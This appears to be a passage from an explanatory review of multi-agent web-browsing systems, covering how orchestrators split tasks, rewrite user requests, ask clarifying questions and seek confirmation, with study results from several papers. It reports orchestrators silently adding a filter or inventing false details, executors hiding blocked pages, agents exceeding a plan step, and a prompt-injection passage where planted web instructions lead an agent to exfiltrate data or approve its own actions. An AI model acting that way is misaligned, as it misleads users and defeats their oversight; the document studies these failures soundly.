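The costs cover calls to Claude but not the hardware that ran the browsing agents. Splitting helped most on Odysseys, whose long tasks often require information from several websites. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried also helped create Odysseys, so the largest gain is on a test they know well. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks are a single sequence of steps. The first graph for those tasks averaged 2.1 nodes, including the combining step, so there was usually only one browsing subtask. The manager raised accuracy slightly, mainly through retries, and nearly doubled the time.

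Using a stronger model as the manager could improve the results even if splitting the task did not help. Koh and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with Qwen as both manager and browsing agent. On Odysseys, success was still 32.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on Claude. On Online-Mind2Web, success was 52.4%, almost the same as for the single agent.

Multi-Agent Computer Use also limited the number of revisions in a smaller test of 36 desktop tasks with a weaker browsing agent. The single agent completed 25.0% of the tasks. Success rose to 27.8%, or one more task, with an initial graph that the manager could not change, to 47.2% with five revisions, and to 58.3% with 10. In this test, nearly all of the benefit came from changing the plan after seeing results rather than from the original split. The sample is small, but WebDART's shopping results are consistent with this. None of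 the 36 tasks measures whether the system understood a person.

Parallel work mainly saved time. On the easy Odysseys tasks, running four browsing agents at a time instead of one cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, excluding delays from the model servers, and raised the success rate from 53.3% to 60.4%.

### A revised instruction can change the request

Each revision also gives the manager another chance to rewrite the user's request. To reduce this risk, Koh and colleagues' prompt requires the manager to produce a "faithful decomposition", which includes only work that the task states or clearly implies. When a request is short and one agent can handle it, the prompt tells the manager to strongly prefer the user's exact words. OpenAgents, by contrast, let its chat agent paraphrase the request.

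These rules cover the first plan better than the later ones. In a run on the pet adoption site Petfinder, the manager first told a browsing agent to find short-haired dogs that were good with children and cats. After that attempt ran out of time, the manager wrote an instruction with a direct web address that included an extra filter, for dogs that were good with other dogs. It told the agent not to worry if that filter didn't work. In the next instruction, the manager described the filter as already applied and asked the agent to add two missing filters, but not to remove the extra one. In a later instruction, it again listed "good with cats/dogs/children" among the filters in place.

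A resumed attempt produced the final list, and Koh and colleagues present the run as a successful recovery. If the extra filter was still active, the list left out any dog whose owner had confirmed only that it was good with children and cats. The list would still look right, because every dog on it would meet the original conditions.

For the Seoul trip, the search for the Joseon Hotel found nothing, so the manager sent an agent to try other spellings, including "Josun Palace Seoul" and "Josun Hotel Seoul". This is a sensible way to recover from a misspelling, but these names may belong to different hotels, and the agent had no way to ask the user which one they meant.

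### An illustration: one budget and two agents

Splitting a request can also produce the wrong result even when each instruction seems reasonable. Suppose a user allows $300 in total for a flight and a hotel. An orchestrator tells one agent to find a flight under $300 and another to find a hotel under $300. They return a $220 flight and a $180 hotel. Both agents followed their instructions, but the trip costs $400, which is $100 over the user's limit.

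If *f* is the price of the flight and *h* the price of the hotel, the user's limit is

*f + h ≤ 300*

The two instructions require only that *f* and *h* each be below 300, so the total could be almost $600. Neither agent can detect the problem, because neither has access to the other's results.

Suppose there is also a $170 flight and a $110 hotel, which together cost $280. No other combination fits the budget. Each search takes 10 minutes.

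With sequential splitting, the orchestrator looks for the flight first and gets the one for $220. It then tells the hotel agent to spend no more than $80, but the agent reports that the cheapest hotel is $110. The orchestrator then asks for a flight of up to $190 and gets the one for $170. This takes three searches, or 30 minutes. Asking for the cheapest flight at the start would have saved 10 minutes, but that flight might leave at five in the morning.

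**Divided budgets.** The orchestrator gives each agent $150, and they search at the same time. This keeps the total within $300, but the flight agent finds nothing at that price. The hotel costs $110, so the orchestrator can add the unused $40 to the flight budget and search again, which brings the total time to 20 minutes. A split of $180 for the flight and $120 for the hotel would have worked the first time, but the orchestrator didn't know the prices.

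With **a final check**, the agents search in parallel under the original instructions, and the orchestrator adds up the results. The addition takes almost no effort, but it only shows that $400 is too much. A second round of searching for cheaper options brings the time to 20 minutes. If each agent had returned both of its options the first time, the orchestrator could have compared the four totals and found the $280 trip after 10 minutes, though the agents' reports would have been longer. This is the best method here as long as the agents only search, because the check comes too late if they have already paid.

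Agent-E would naturally use the sequential method, which works if the planner subtracts the price of the flight from the budget. WebDART is well suited to the final check, because it gathers the options first and its program can add up every combination. In Multi-Agent Computer Use, the manager can either draw an arrow from the flight to the hotel and write the remaining budget into the hotel instruction, or run both searches at once and compare the results when it re-plans. The flight instruction for the Seoul trip was already to find the three to five cheapest options, which would make that comparison easier.

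The manager would have to find the problem while re-planning. The combining step has the original task, so it could tell the user that the trip is over budget, but it cannot start another search. Its prompt includes an instruction to combine the findings but does not mention checking them against the user's limits. None of the three papers reports how often agents stay within a limit that applies to several subtasks together.

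### The tests start with a clear goal

The success rates measure how often the agents carried out a written task. To build Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues removed vague or ambiguous tasks and reworded others for clarity. Their automatic judge receives the task description, the agent's actions and screenshots, and identifies the task's requirements from the description. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also lets an agent score 100% without ever having to interpret an unclear request.

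In the WebChoreArena tests, Yang and colleagues resolved some ambiguities by including the same tips for using the websites in every agent's prompt. For example, an order counts as "out of delivery" if its status is "processing", and the agent should not send an email when the task is only to draft it. In an ordinary conversation, a chat agent would have to infer these things or ask.

Another example in WebDART's prompt is a task to count how many of the latest 200 hotel reviews mention noise or quiet, and the suggested method is to search for the words. This correctly answers the question as worded, but it wouldn't be enough for the user who wants a quiet hotel, since a review that says "not quiet at all" also contains the word "quiet".

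Designers sometimes decide in advance how to interpret a user's request. In their prompt for the manager, Koh and colleagues include a request for a New York hotel at the "lowest price possible". They write that searching four booking sites would be wrong, because the user asked to find a hotel, not to compare sites. One search is faster, but a user who meant "lowest price possible" literally might prefer the comparison.

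The scores are still relevant to intent, because an agent that misses explicit requirements is unlikely to meet unstated ones. Even with the manager, the system missed at least one requirement on about two-thirds of the Odysseys tasks. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of the errors made by OpenAI's Operator, the strongest agent in their 2025 test, involved filters or sorting. Operator also often missed or misapplied limits on numbers and dates, even though these requirements were all in the text it received.

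Agent-E has a mode that lets it ask the user to clarify an ambiguous task. Abuelsaad and colleagues switched it off for their evaluation because they knew of no web benchmark that included a person to answer its questions.

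## Magentic-UI and ChatGPT agent: asking the user when a request is unclear

The simplest way to find out what a user meant is to ask, which Agent-E could not do in its tests. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, July 2025) describes an open-source prototype built at Microsoft to study this kind of exchange between users and agents. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released the same month, could also ask questions, but a single model both talked with the user and operated the browser.

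### The user can edit the plan before browsing starts

Magentic-UI has an orchestrator that talks with the user and directs several executors. One of them, WebSurfer, is the browsing agent, and others write code or handle files. When the user types in a task, the orchestrator first considers whether the task is clear, and asks a question if it isn't. It then writes a plan and shows it to the user. The plan is a list of steps with three parts each:

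*step = (agent name, title, details)*

For the hotel request, one step might read, "WebSurfer. Find hotels near the congress. Search for hotels in Lisbon under $200 a night from 9 to 12 March, and choose ones in quiet neighbourhoods." A user who wants a room away from the street can see that the step applies "quiet" to the neighbourhood instead of the room. The user can edit the text or type a comment, and the orchestrator then updates the plan. WebSurfer doesn't start until the user accepts the plan.

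The orchestrator asks a question only when it detects that something is unclear, but an editable plan lets the user catch misunderstandings that the orchestrator misses. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the orchestrator plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, so the orchestrator has no reason to ask a question, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change the plan.

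Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary sentences for the plan because users have to be able to read it. A Python program could be more flexible, but most people would find it hard to check. The steps also have to run in order, with no branches or parallel work. A long plan still takes effort to review, and users are less likely to notice a missing "do not book" than a wrong date.

The user approves the plan, but not each instruction the orchestrator later writes from the original request, the accepted plan and the current step. WebSurfer can then take several browser actions, and if one fails, it can try another approach without returning to the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more in a step than the step described. A user who accepted "find hotels" might not expect WebSurfer to start filling in a reservation form.

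### Questions that come up during browsing

Some questions arise only after the browsing agent opens a website. For example, the hotel may be full, or the $185 room may have a shared bathroom. If a product is unavailable, Magentic-UI can ask the user about a substitute.

Magentic-UI's orchestrator comes from *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Microsoft system that worked without a user. That orchestrator kept a "task ledger" of known facts, things to find out, educated guesses and the plan. At every step, it filled in a "progress ledger" by answering five questions: whether the task was complete, whether the team of agents was repeating itself, whether it was making progress, which agent should act next, and what to tell that agent. If the team stalled more than twice, the orchestrator revised the plan. In this version, WebSurfer took only one browser action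 per instruction and then reported what was on the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the expert has to tell someone else what to click.

Magentic-One could record a guess about an unclear detail, but it couldn't ask the user. Magentic-UI adds the user to the team, so the orchestrator can assign steps to the user much as it assigns them to WebSurfer. The user can also interrupt, as in OpenAgents, and make a change in the browser before the agent continues. In one of the paper's examples, an employee picks a different seat on a shuttle that the agent is booking.

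Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt users as little as possible, so they instructed the orchestrator to do its best with the other agents before asking for help. This works well for a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors, because the browsing agent gets stuck and the orchestrator can detect that it needs a person. An ambiguous request may not cause such a failure. If the user wanted a quiet room in the centre and WebSurfer finds 20 hotels in quiet suburbs, the task still appears to be going well.

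According to Mozannar and colleagues, it is difficult to improve this rule because there is no clear record of when an agent should have asked. In principle, a question is worthwhile when

*p × C > q*

where *p* is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, *C* is the cost of a wrong guess, and *q* is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the agent has misunderstood "quiet", and a new search would take 10 minutes. Guessing costs four minutes on average, so a question that takes the user 30 seconds is worth asking. For a non-refundable booking, *C* is so high that the agent should ask even if it is almost certain. But the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and when it confidently misreads a request, its estimate will be close to zero.

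### What a simulated user contributed

Mozannar and colleagues used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require browsing, reading files and writing code, to test the value of human help. All of Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o. In two versions of the test, a separate language model without tools played the user. In one version, this was o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o on many tasks. In the other, it was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each task.

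The simulated user could comment on the orchestrator's plan and answer requests for help. If Magentic-UI produced no final answer, the simulated user gave one instead.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks where Magentic-UI asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

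Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even a little human feedback could improve performance considerably. The improvement is large, but most of it probably didn't come from the agent asking for help. With o4-mini, Magentic-UI answered about 20 more tasks correctly than it did alone, but it asked for help in only about seven. At least 13 of the extra correct answers must have come from something else, such as comments on the plan, final answers from the simulated user, or chance differences between runs.

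The result for the simulated user with a human-written plan is harder to interpret because these plans often contained the correct answer. Magentic-UI answered about 35 more tasks correctly and asked for help in about 16. In 18% of the tasks, or about 29, it relied on the simulated user for the final answer. Mozannar and colleagues adjusted the prompt to stop the simulated user from giving the answer away, but the user still did so in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself. They do not report how many of the simulated user's final answers were correct. If most were, much of the improvement came from the simulated user completing the task for the agent.

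The Magentic-UI paper describes its results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user could step in at any time. A real user does have more ways to help than a simulated one, but few people have a written solution to the task they are delegating.

The test is also a weak measure of how the agent handles unclear requests, because GAIA questions, though difficult, each have one correct answer. In one example, the agent has to find the identification number of an order of fungi in a botanical database and calculate the check digit that number would have if it were a book's ISBN. A better test would give the simulated user a preference that the request left out, such as a room away from the street, and record whether the agent asked about it and how many unnecessary questions it asked.

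### People wanted more questions and fewer approvals

Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting recipes for tuna appetizers, and comparing annual passes with daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. They often edited the plans to add their own preferences, but three were disappointed that Magentic-UI did not take their changes into account.

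Five participants wanted Magentic-UI to ask more questions when a task lacked detail. One said it should ask about basics such as budget and whether the user was vegan before recommending restaurants. In the aquarium task, it assumed that one participant was not a Washington resident instead of asking. Two participants preferred to answer several questions at once rather than be interrupted repeatedly.

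Participants were less happy with some of the approval requests. Magentic-UI's developers sort actions by whether the user can undo them. Scrolling never requires approval, while uploading a file always does. Some clicks are harmless and others are not, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user about each one. Six participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

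The study was small and its participants already had some familiarity with agents, so the exact numbers may not apply to other users. The two complaints are compatible, because the answer to a question about budget gives the agent information it doesn't have, whereas a request to approve a shopping cart usually gets a "yes". Designers who reduce all interruptions equally would remove some questions that people want.

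Too many requests can also lead people to approve things without reading them. Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, but some participants' comments suggest they weren't checking carefully. One was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the interface was new. Another noticed that Magentic-UI wasn't using the aquarium's official website for prices and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." People may be more careful in a study than they are at home.

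### Some browsing agents have no way to ask

An executor can ask the user a question only if its designers give it a way to. Subagents in Nous Research's Hermes assistant cannot use "clarify", the tool for asking the user a question, according to the company's guide *Delegation & Parallel Work*. Like Anthropic's subagents, they work only from what the parent agent sends them, and they return a summary. Nous Research advises against delegating tasks that need user input.

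Suppose a Hermes subagent is looking for a hotel near "the conference" and finds two conferences in Lisbon that week. It can guess, or stop and explain the problem in its summary. If it explains, the parent can ask the user and delegate the task again, but it has to pass on both the user's answer and anything useful the first subagent found. If the first subagent guesses and doesn't mention the second conference in its summary, neither the parent nor the user will know there was a choice.

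The parent could avoid some of this by asking the user questions before it delegates, but it may not know which details will matter until a subagent has opened the website. One advantage of the restriction is that the parent can combine the subagents' questions. Hermes can run 10 subagents at a time by default, so the user might otherwise receive 10 separate sets of questions.

In Magentic-UI, questions to the user go through the orchestrator, but approval requests are more direct. The program checks each action that WebSurfer proposes and can ask the user to approve it before it happens. WebSurfer can therefore pause just before making a reservation, even if the orchestrator's instructions didn't mention bookings. If WebSurfer can't determine what "quiet" means, however, the question has to go through the orchestrator to reach the user.

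### ChatGPT agent combined conversation and browsing

ChatGPT agent avoided this problem by removing the separation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company combined ChatGPT's conversational abilities with those of its earlier products Operator, which worked on websites, and deep research, which analysed information and wrote reports. One model could talk with the user, open a page in a visual or text browser, run code, and return to the conversation. Its virtual computer kept the task's context as the model moved between these tools.

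In this design, the model that receives the user's request also controls the browser, so it doesn't have to write instructions for a browsing agent. If the user says "don't book yet", there is no sub-instruction that could omit that restriction.

The model can still misread or click the wrong thing, and it loses the short context that a separate chat agent would have. OpenAI published results for tasks such as finding obscure information online, where ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%, but the announcement has no figure for how often the agent kept to the limits users set.

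ChatGPT agent could ask for more details when it needed them, and the user could interrupt to clarify or change the task without losing the agent's earlier progress. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent description of the product, adds that the agent could sometimes continue if the user didn't answer. This may be reasonable when the question is which neighbourhood to search first, but it would be a serious problem if the question was whether to make a booking.

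OpenAI also removed one possible reason for users to dislike clarifying questions. According to its *ChatGPT agent* help page, only new requests counted towards a user's monthly limit, which was 40 messages on the Plus plan, so answering a question took time but did not use up a message.

### How often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation

OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with consequences outside the conversation, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often it did so. The measure is called recall:

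*recall = relevant actions for which the agent asked first ÷ all relevant actions*

Overall recall was 91.0%, similar to the 90.8% and 92.1% scored by the two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. The agent did better on particularly important actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can edit a shared document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

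OpenAI does not report how many cases it tested, so the perfect scores are hard to judge. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about *3/n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 cases, that would be 1%, or one unapproved purchase in every 100. Real websites may also differ from those in the test.

Recall does not count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI's categories may also not cover everything a particular user wants to control. Someone might be happy for the agent to buy train tickets but not want it to contact a hotel, even to ask a simple question. Later work tests automatic checks for these individual limits.

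The system card has no corresponding figure for clarifying questions. Asking the user to confirm a booking can sometimes make up for a question the agent failed to ask, since the booking page usually shows the hotel, dates and price. But the page is unlikely to show whether the room faces a busy street, so a user could check everything on it, confirm and still get the wrong room.

Confirmation also depends on the user paying attention. Suppose *c* is the share of mistaken actions for which the agent asks, and *r* is the share of those requests that the user reads carefully enough to notice the mistake. The share of mistakes that confirmation prevents is

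*c × r*

An agent can score better on recall while protecting the user less. If it asks about 91% of mistaken actions and the user catches 90% of those, confirmation prevents about 82% of the mistakes. If a designer raised the 91% to 99% by adding many more requests, and the user became less attentive and caught only 60%, confirmation would prevent about 59%. The 90% and 60% are invented, since neither OpenAI nor Mozannar and colleagues measured users' attention.

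OpenAI's "Watch Mode" partly addressed inattention by pausing the agent on sensitive websites, such as email or bank accounts, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This ensured that the user was nearby, but not that they were reading. It also made delegation less convenient. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to do something else while the agent worked, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

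Confirmation also gives some protection against instructions that attackers plant in web pages. Such text may be invisible to the user but contain instructions to send private information to someone else. In OpenAI's tests of the visual browser, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it find private data and send it out. These figures exclude the product's other safeguards. The problem continued with newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those in direct chat. A confirmation request lets the user stop a suspicious email or payment, but it doesn't help if the agent leaks data through an action that requires no approval. Confirmation also works only if the agent can't approve its own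 requests. None of 24 attack scenarios worked against Magentic-UI's normal settings, but when Mozannar and colleagues disabled its protections, the agent followed planted instructions to log in to its own interface and approve actions there.

### ChatGPT Work has replaced ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now directs its users to ChatGPT Work, which it introduced on 9 July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). ChatGPT Work can spend hours on a project, breaking it into smaller steps and completing them independently. OpenAI described its 2025 product as a single system, but it does not explain whether one agent carries out all of ChatGPT Work's steps or hands some to other agents.

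Users can still answer questions, change direction, approve important actions and decide when ChatGPT Work should check in with them. For some actions in connected apps, OpenAI has added an automatic review by another model, mainly to prevent the unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. This review could catch a confidential file being sent to the wrong person, even if the user had stopped reading approval requests. It is less suited to checking whether a hotel is quiet enough, because the answer depends on what the user wants.

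ChatGPT Work browses websites through a feature called cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that users don't have to select it, because ChatGPT decides when a task requires browsing. In an earlier version of these instructions, OpenAI advised users to include any relevant constraints and the result they wanted in their request. That advice helps when users know what to include, but someone who has never booked a room above a bar may not think to mention noise.

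MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes three settings for website access. By default, the agent always asks before using a site. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. Consequential actions need separate confirmation, so a user can stop the questions about websites without giving the agent permission to make purchases.

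This separation would address some of the complaints from Magentic-UI's participants, provided that users can act on the requests. In MacStories' trial, the cloud browser sometimes asked the reviewer to take over, but the reviewer couldn't, in part because the interface had frozen.

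## Lost in Delegation (2026): what happens when an orchestrator rewrites the question

An agent that doesn't ask the user about an unclear request has to guess. If it then delegates the task, it may write the guess into the sub-instruction as though the user had said it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how often orchestrators add such details and compared delegation with a single agent that does its own searching. All the questions are about facts, such as the year a book came out, so a wrong detail is easy to identify. The agents searched the web and read pages but did not click through websites or fill in forms.

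### Four ways to answer the same questions

Each question asked for a few unrelated facts of the same type. There were four sets:

- the release years of five popular books
- the ages of the winners of a particular Nobel Prize when they received it
- the GDP growth of four countries in a given year
- the launch years of four products that had won a design award

Each set had an older part, with facts from 2014 to 2021, and a recent part, with facts from 2025 and 2026. The older facts date from before the end of every model's training data. The recent facts became available only after it, so the models had to look them up.

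The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller Qwen3-30B. Each model answered the questions in four setups:

1. With no tools, it answered from memory.
2. As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages.
3. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator split the question and sent each part to an executor that could search.
4. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer parts of the question from memory.

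The orchestrator could not search in either delegation setup. The same model was both orchestrator and executor, but in separate contexts. Each executor started with only its general instructions and the orchestrator's sub-instruction. It returned only a final answer, so the orchestrator never saw the searches or the pages.

If question *i* asks for *Mᵢ* facts and the model gets *cᵢ* of them right, its accuracy over *N* questions is

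*accuracy = (1/N) × (c₁/M₁ + c₂/M₂ + … + c_N/M_N)*

A model that finds two of five release years therefore scores 0.4 on that question.

Delegation allowed more searches and page visits in total. For five books, a single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. An orchestrator could call an executor 10 times, with two searches and three pages per call, for a total of 20 searches and 30 pages. But the single agent could use five searches on one difficult title, while an executor had to answer after two.

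### Delegation did worse on recent facts

These are the averages across the four models and four sets of questions:

| Setup | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation matched the single agent on older facts but scored nine points lower on recent ones, even though its executors had the same search tools. Optional delegation was slightly worse, partly because orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory and were sometimes wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 from memory as the release year of the 2018 novel *The Room on Rue Amélie*, but found the right year when it had to delegate.

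GPT-5 was the strongest single agent and lost the most from delegation. On GDP growth in 2025, it scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On books from 2026, it scored 0.91, 0.52 and 0.60, in the same order. GPT-5's losses on these two sets account for about five of the nine points by which forced delegation trailed the single agent on recent facts, so the average overstates the loss for the other models.

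Forced delegation beat the single agent in 10 of the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, tied in one and lost in 21. Six of the 10 wins were Qwen's, out of its eight tests. Qwen gained 25 points on recent products, and its score on older Nobel questions rose from 0.82 to 1.00. It was the weakest single agent on books, Nobel Prizes and GDP, and may have benefited from handling one fact at a time. Claude also improved on recent GDP questions, from 0.68 to 0.73 with either kind of delegation.

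### Orchestrators added false details

The question about books asks for "the release year for each of the following" and lists titles. It apparently doesn't mention that they are books, since Stojanovska and colleagues count "book" or "novel" as a detail the model added. A model can tell that they are books if it knows the titles, but otherwise it has to guess or search.

One of the titles was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The executor returned 2015, which was the right year for the song but the wrong answer to the user's question. A more capable executor would have returned the same year, because the mistake was in the sub-instruction.

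Stojanovska and colleagues used another language model to find these additions and then checked whether they were right. The table shows how often models were right about the kind of work, such as a novel, film or song, when they added that detail to their first search or sub-instruction.

| Model | Older books, single agent | Older books, forced delegation | 2026 books, single agent | 2026 books, forced delegation |
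|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 93% | 63% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 58% | 28% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | 69% | – | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these percentages may be based on only a few additions, but in every model the details were much less reliable for new books. GPT-5 named authors less often for new books than for old ones, which suggests that it partly recognised the gap in its knowledge, but every author it named for a new book was wrong.

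False details did less harm when the agent that added them also did the searching. As a single agent, Claude was wrong every time it added what type of work a 2026 book was, yet it still scored 0.90 on those books. A single agent that searches for a song and finds a novel can reread the user's question and see that a novel also fits. An executor told to find a song can't make that check because it doesn't have the user's question.

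An executor can also overlook search results that show the orchestrator's question is wrong. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked for the release year of the most notable film with that title. The executor guessed 1913, even though its search results included evidence of the novel three times, and GPT-5 gave 1913 as its final answer.

The orchestrator's prompt may have contributed to the problem by requiring each part of the task to be "self-contained". The requirement is sensible because the executor sees nothing else of the question. But an orchestrator that doesn't know what *The Calamity Club* is can only make the sub-instruction look complete by making something up.

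Removing all added details would also remove useful ones. The orchestrator correctly added the author Kristen Ashley to a question about *Sebring*, a 2016 book, which helped the executor find the right work. With the title alone, the executor might have found the racetrack in Florida.

### Blocked pages and repeated questions

Some websites block automated visitors. Single agents were blocked in 13% of their attempts to open a page, compared with 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. For facts where an agent encountered a blocked page, single agents still found the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

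A single agent that hits an error sees it and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of the error only if the executor mentions it. In one GDP task, the orchestrator told an executor to use the World Bank's website, and the site blocked the executor. The executor did not report this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that failed for the same reason. The World Bank was a good source, and Stojanovska and colleagues took their correct answers from its data, but the orchestrator needed to know that the executor couldn't open the page.

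The missing reports probably don't explain the whole difference in accuracy. The delegated setups did worse in general, and the facts they were looking for when they hit blocked pages may have been harder to find.

Orchestrators also immediately delegated the same task again after an executor had answered it correctly, which happened for 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about recent ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of tasks on the older GDP questions, where it still scored 0.98 with forced delegation, so the repeats mainly added time and expense. Orchestrators may repeat tasks because a bare number gives them little evidence that the answer is correct.

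Disputing a correct answer was much rarer, at 0.3% for older facts and 0.2% for recent ones. In one case, the executor returned the correct publication year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, but gpt-oss-120b put it at 2022 and treated the executor's answer as wrong.

### Two fixes made little difference

Stojanovska and colleagues first told the agents not to repeat searches that meant the same thing, such as "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" followed by "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". On the books questions, the share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

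Lost in Delegation then tested an instruction telling executors to report any page they couldn't open, including its address. With forced delegation, GPT-5's score on the GDP questions rose from 0.35 to 0.44, which closed only about a sixth of the gap to the single agent's 0.89. With optional delegation, it rose from 0.43 to 0.51. The scores of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.73 to 0.64 with forced delegation and from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation. There were only 30 questions, and both of GPT-5's new scores are within the margin of error of the old ones, so the instruction may have had little effect on either model.

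Another option is to send the orchestrator the executor's complete record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* suggests that this could preserve the information, because a fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had produced it. But the web pages in the record would fill up the orchestrator's context, which delegation is supposed to prevent.

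### Limits of the experiment

The recent question sets are small and include 100 books and 24 Nobel Prize winners. The 30 questions about recent products reuse 20 products, and the GDP questions reuse 25 countries. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer unsupported guesses. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test a strong orchestrator with a different model as its executor.

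The single agent and the executor also had different prompts. The single agent had instructions to search if it didn't know an answer, while the executor had instructions to use its tools "judiciously" and to skip them if it already knew the answer. This wording may have discouraged executors from searching, in which case part of the loss came from the prompt rather than from delegation.

The models also had no user to ask. In a conversation, a chat agent could have asked the user whether *The Night We Met* was a book or a song.

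### Systems in which delegation helped

Anthropic reported that its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 led a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, performed 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the underlying scores. In one example, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

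Anthropic attributes the gain largely to processing more text. Its evidence is that token use explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed some of the gap, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe an orchestrator that never uses the web or runs code itself. Instead, it creates an executor for each subtask by choosing four things:

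*executor = (instruction, context, tools, model)*

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, AOrchestra answered 80.0% of GAIA questions correctly on the first attempt. OpenHands, the best of the other systems tested, scored 66.1%, and a simple single agent scored 49.1%. AOrchestra cost $0.79 per question, compared with $0.07 for the simple agent.

Ruan and colleagues also varied what the orchestrator passed on in the context field, using 50 GAIA questions. They report average accuracy of 86% with no context, 84% with the orchestrator's entire context, and 96% with selected context. These averages don't match their results by difficulty level, which add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context still did best by these counts, but by only four questions.

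AOrchestra's orchestrator also invents details. One question was how many of the 12 figures in a Chinese zodiac set, shown in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, had a visible hand. In its first instruction, the orchestrator supplied catalogue numbers from memory and suggested that the figures were Tang dynasty ceramics. The executor reported that the numbers belonged to unrelated works. In the second instruction, the orchestrator told the next executor not to use those numbers, but still described the figures as probably Tang. By the third instruction, it had identified the right set, which was made of jade in the Qing dynasty. It reached the correct answer, 11, after 10 attempts, at a cost of about $3.

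The orchestrator began with a mistake much like GPT-5's about the song, but recovered because the executor's report showed that the detail was wrong. AOrchestra's executors are supposed to return error messages as well as results, and another model reviews what they did and lists any remaining problems. In Stojanovska and colleagues' setup, the executor that researched the song returned a plausible year, and nothing alerted the orchestrator to the mistake.

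*ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024), an earlier system that comes closer to real browsing, lets agents create further agents, which can delegate in turn. On 271 WebArena tasks, which involve operating websites, it completed 20.3% with GPT-4o, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4o alone, a difference of about 11 tasks. In a travel-planning test, 2.8% of plans met every requirement with delegation and none did without it, but the delegated plans satisfied a smaller share of the individual limits, such as budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the grading program, which penalised sensible entries such as "packed lunch".

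### Why the results differ

Task size is probably one reason. A single agent looking up five release years can open at most 15 pages, which may not strain its context. The board-member question covers dozens of companies, so a single agent has far more to read and remember. This explanation fits Koh and colleagues' browsing results, where splitting helped most on long tasks.

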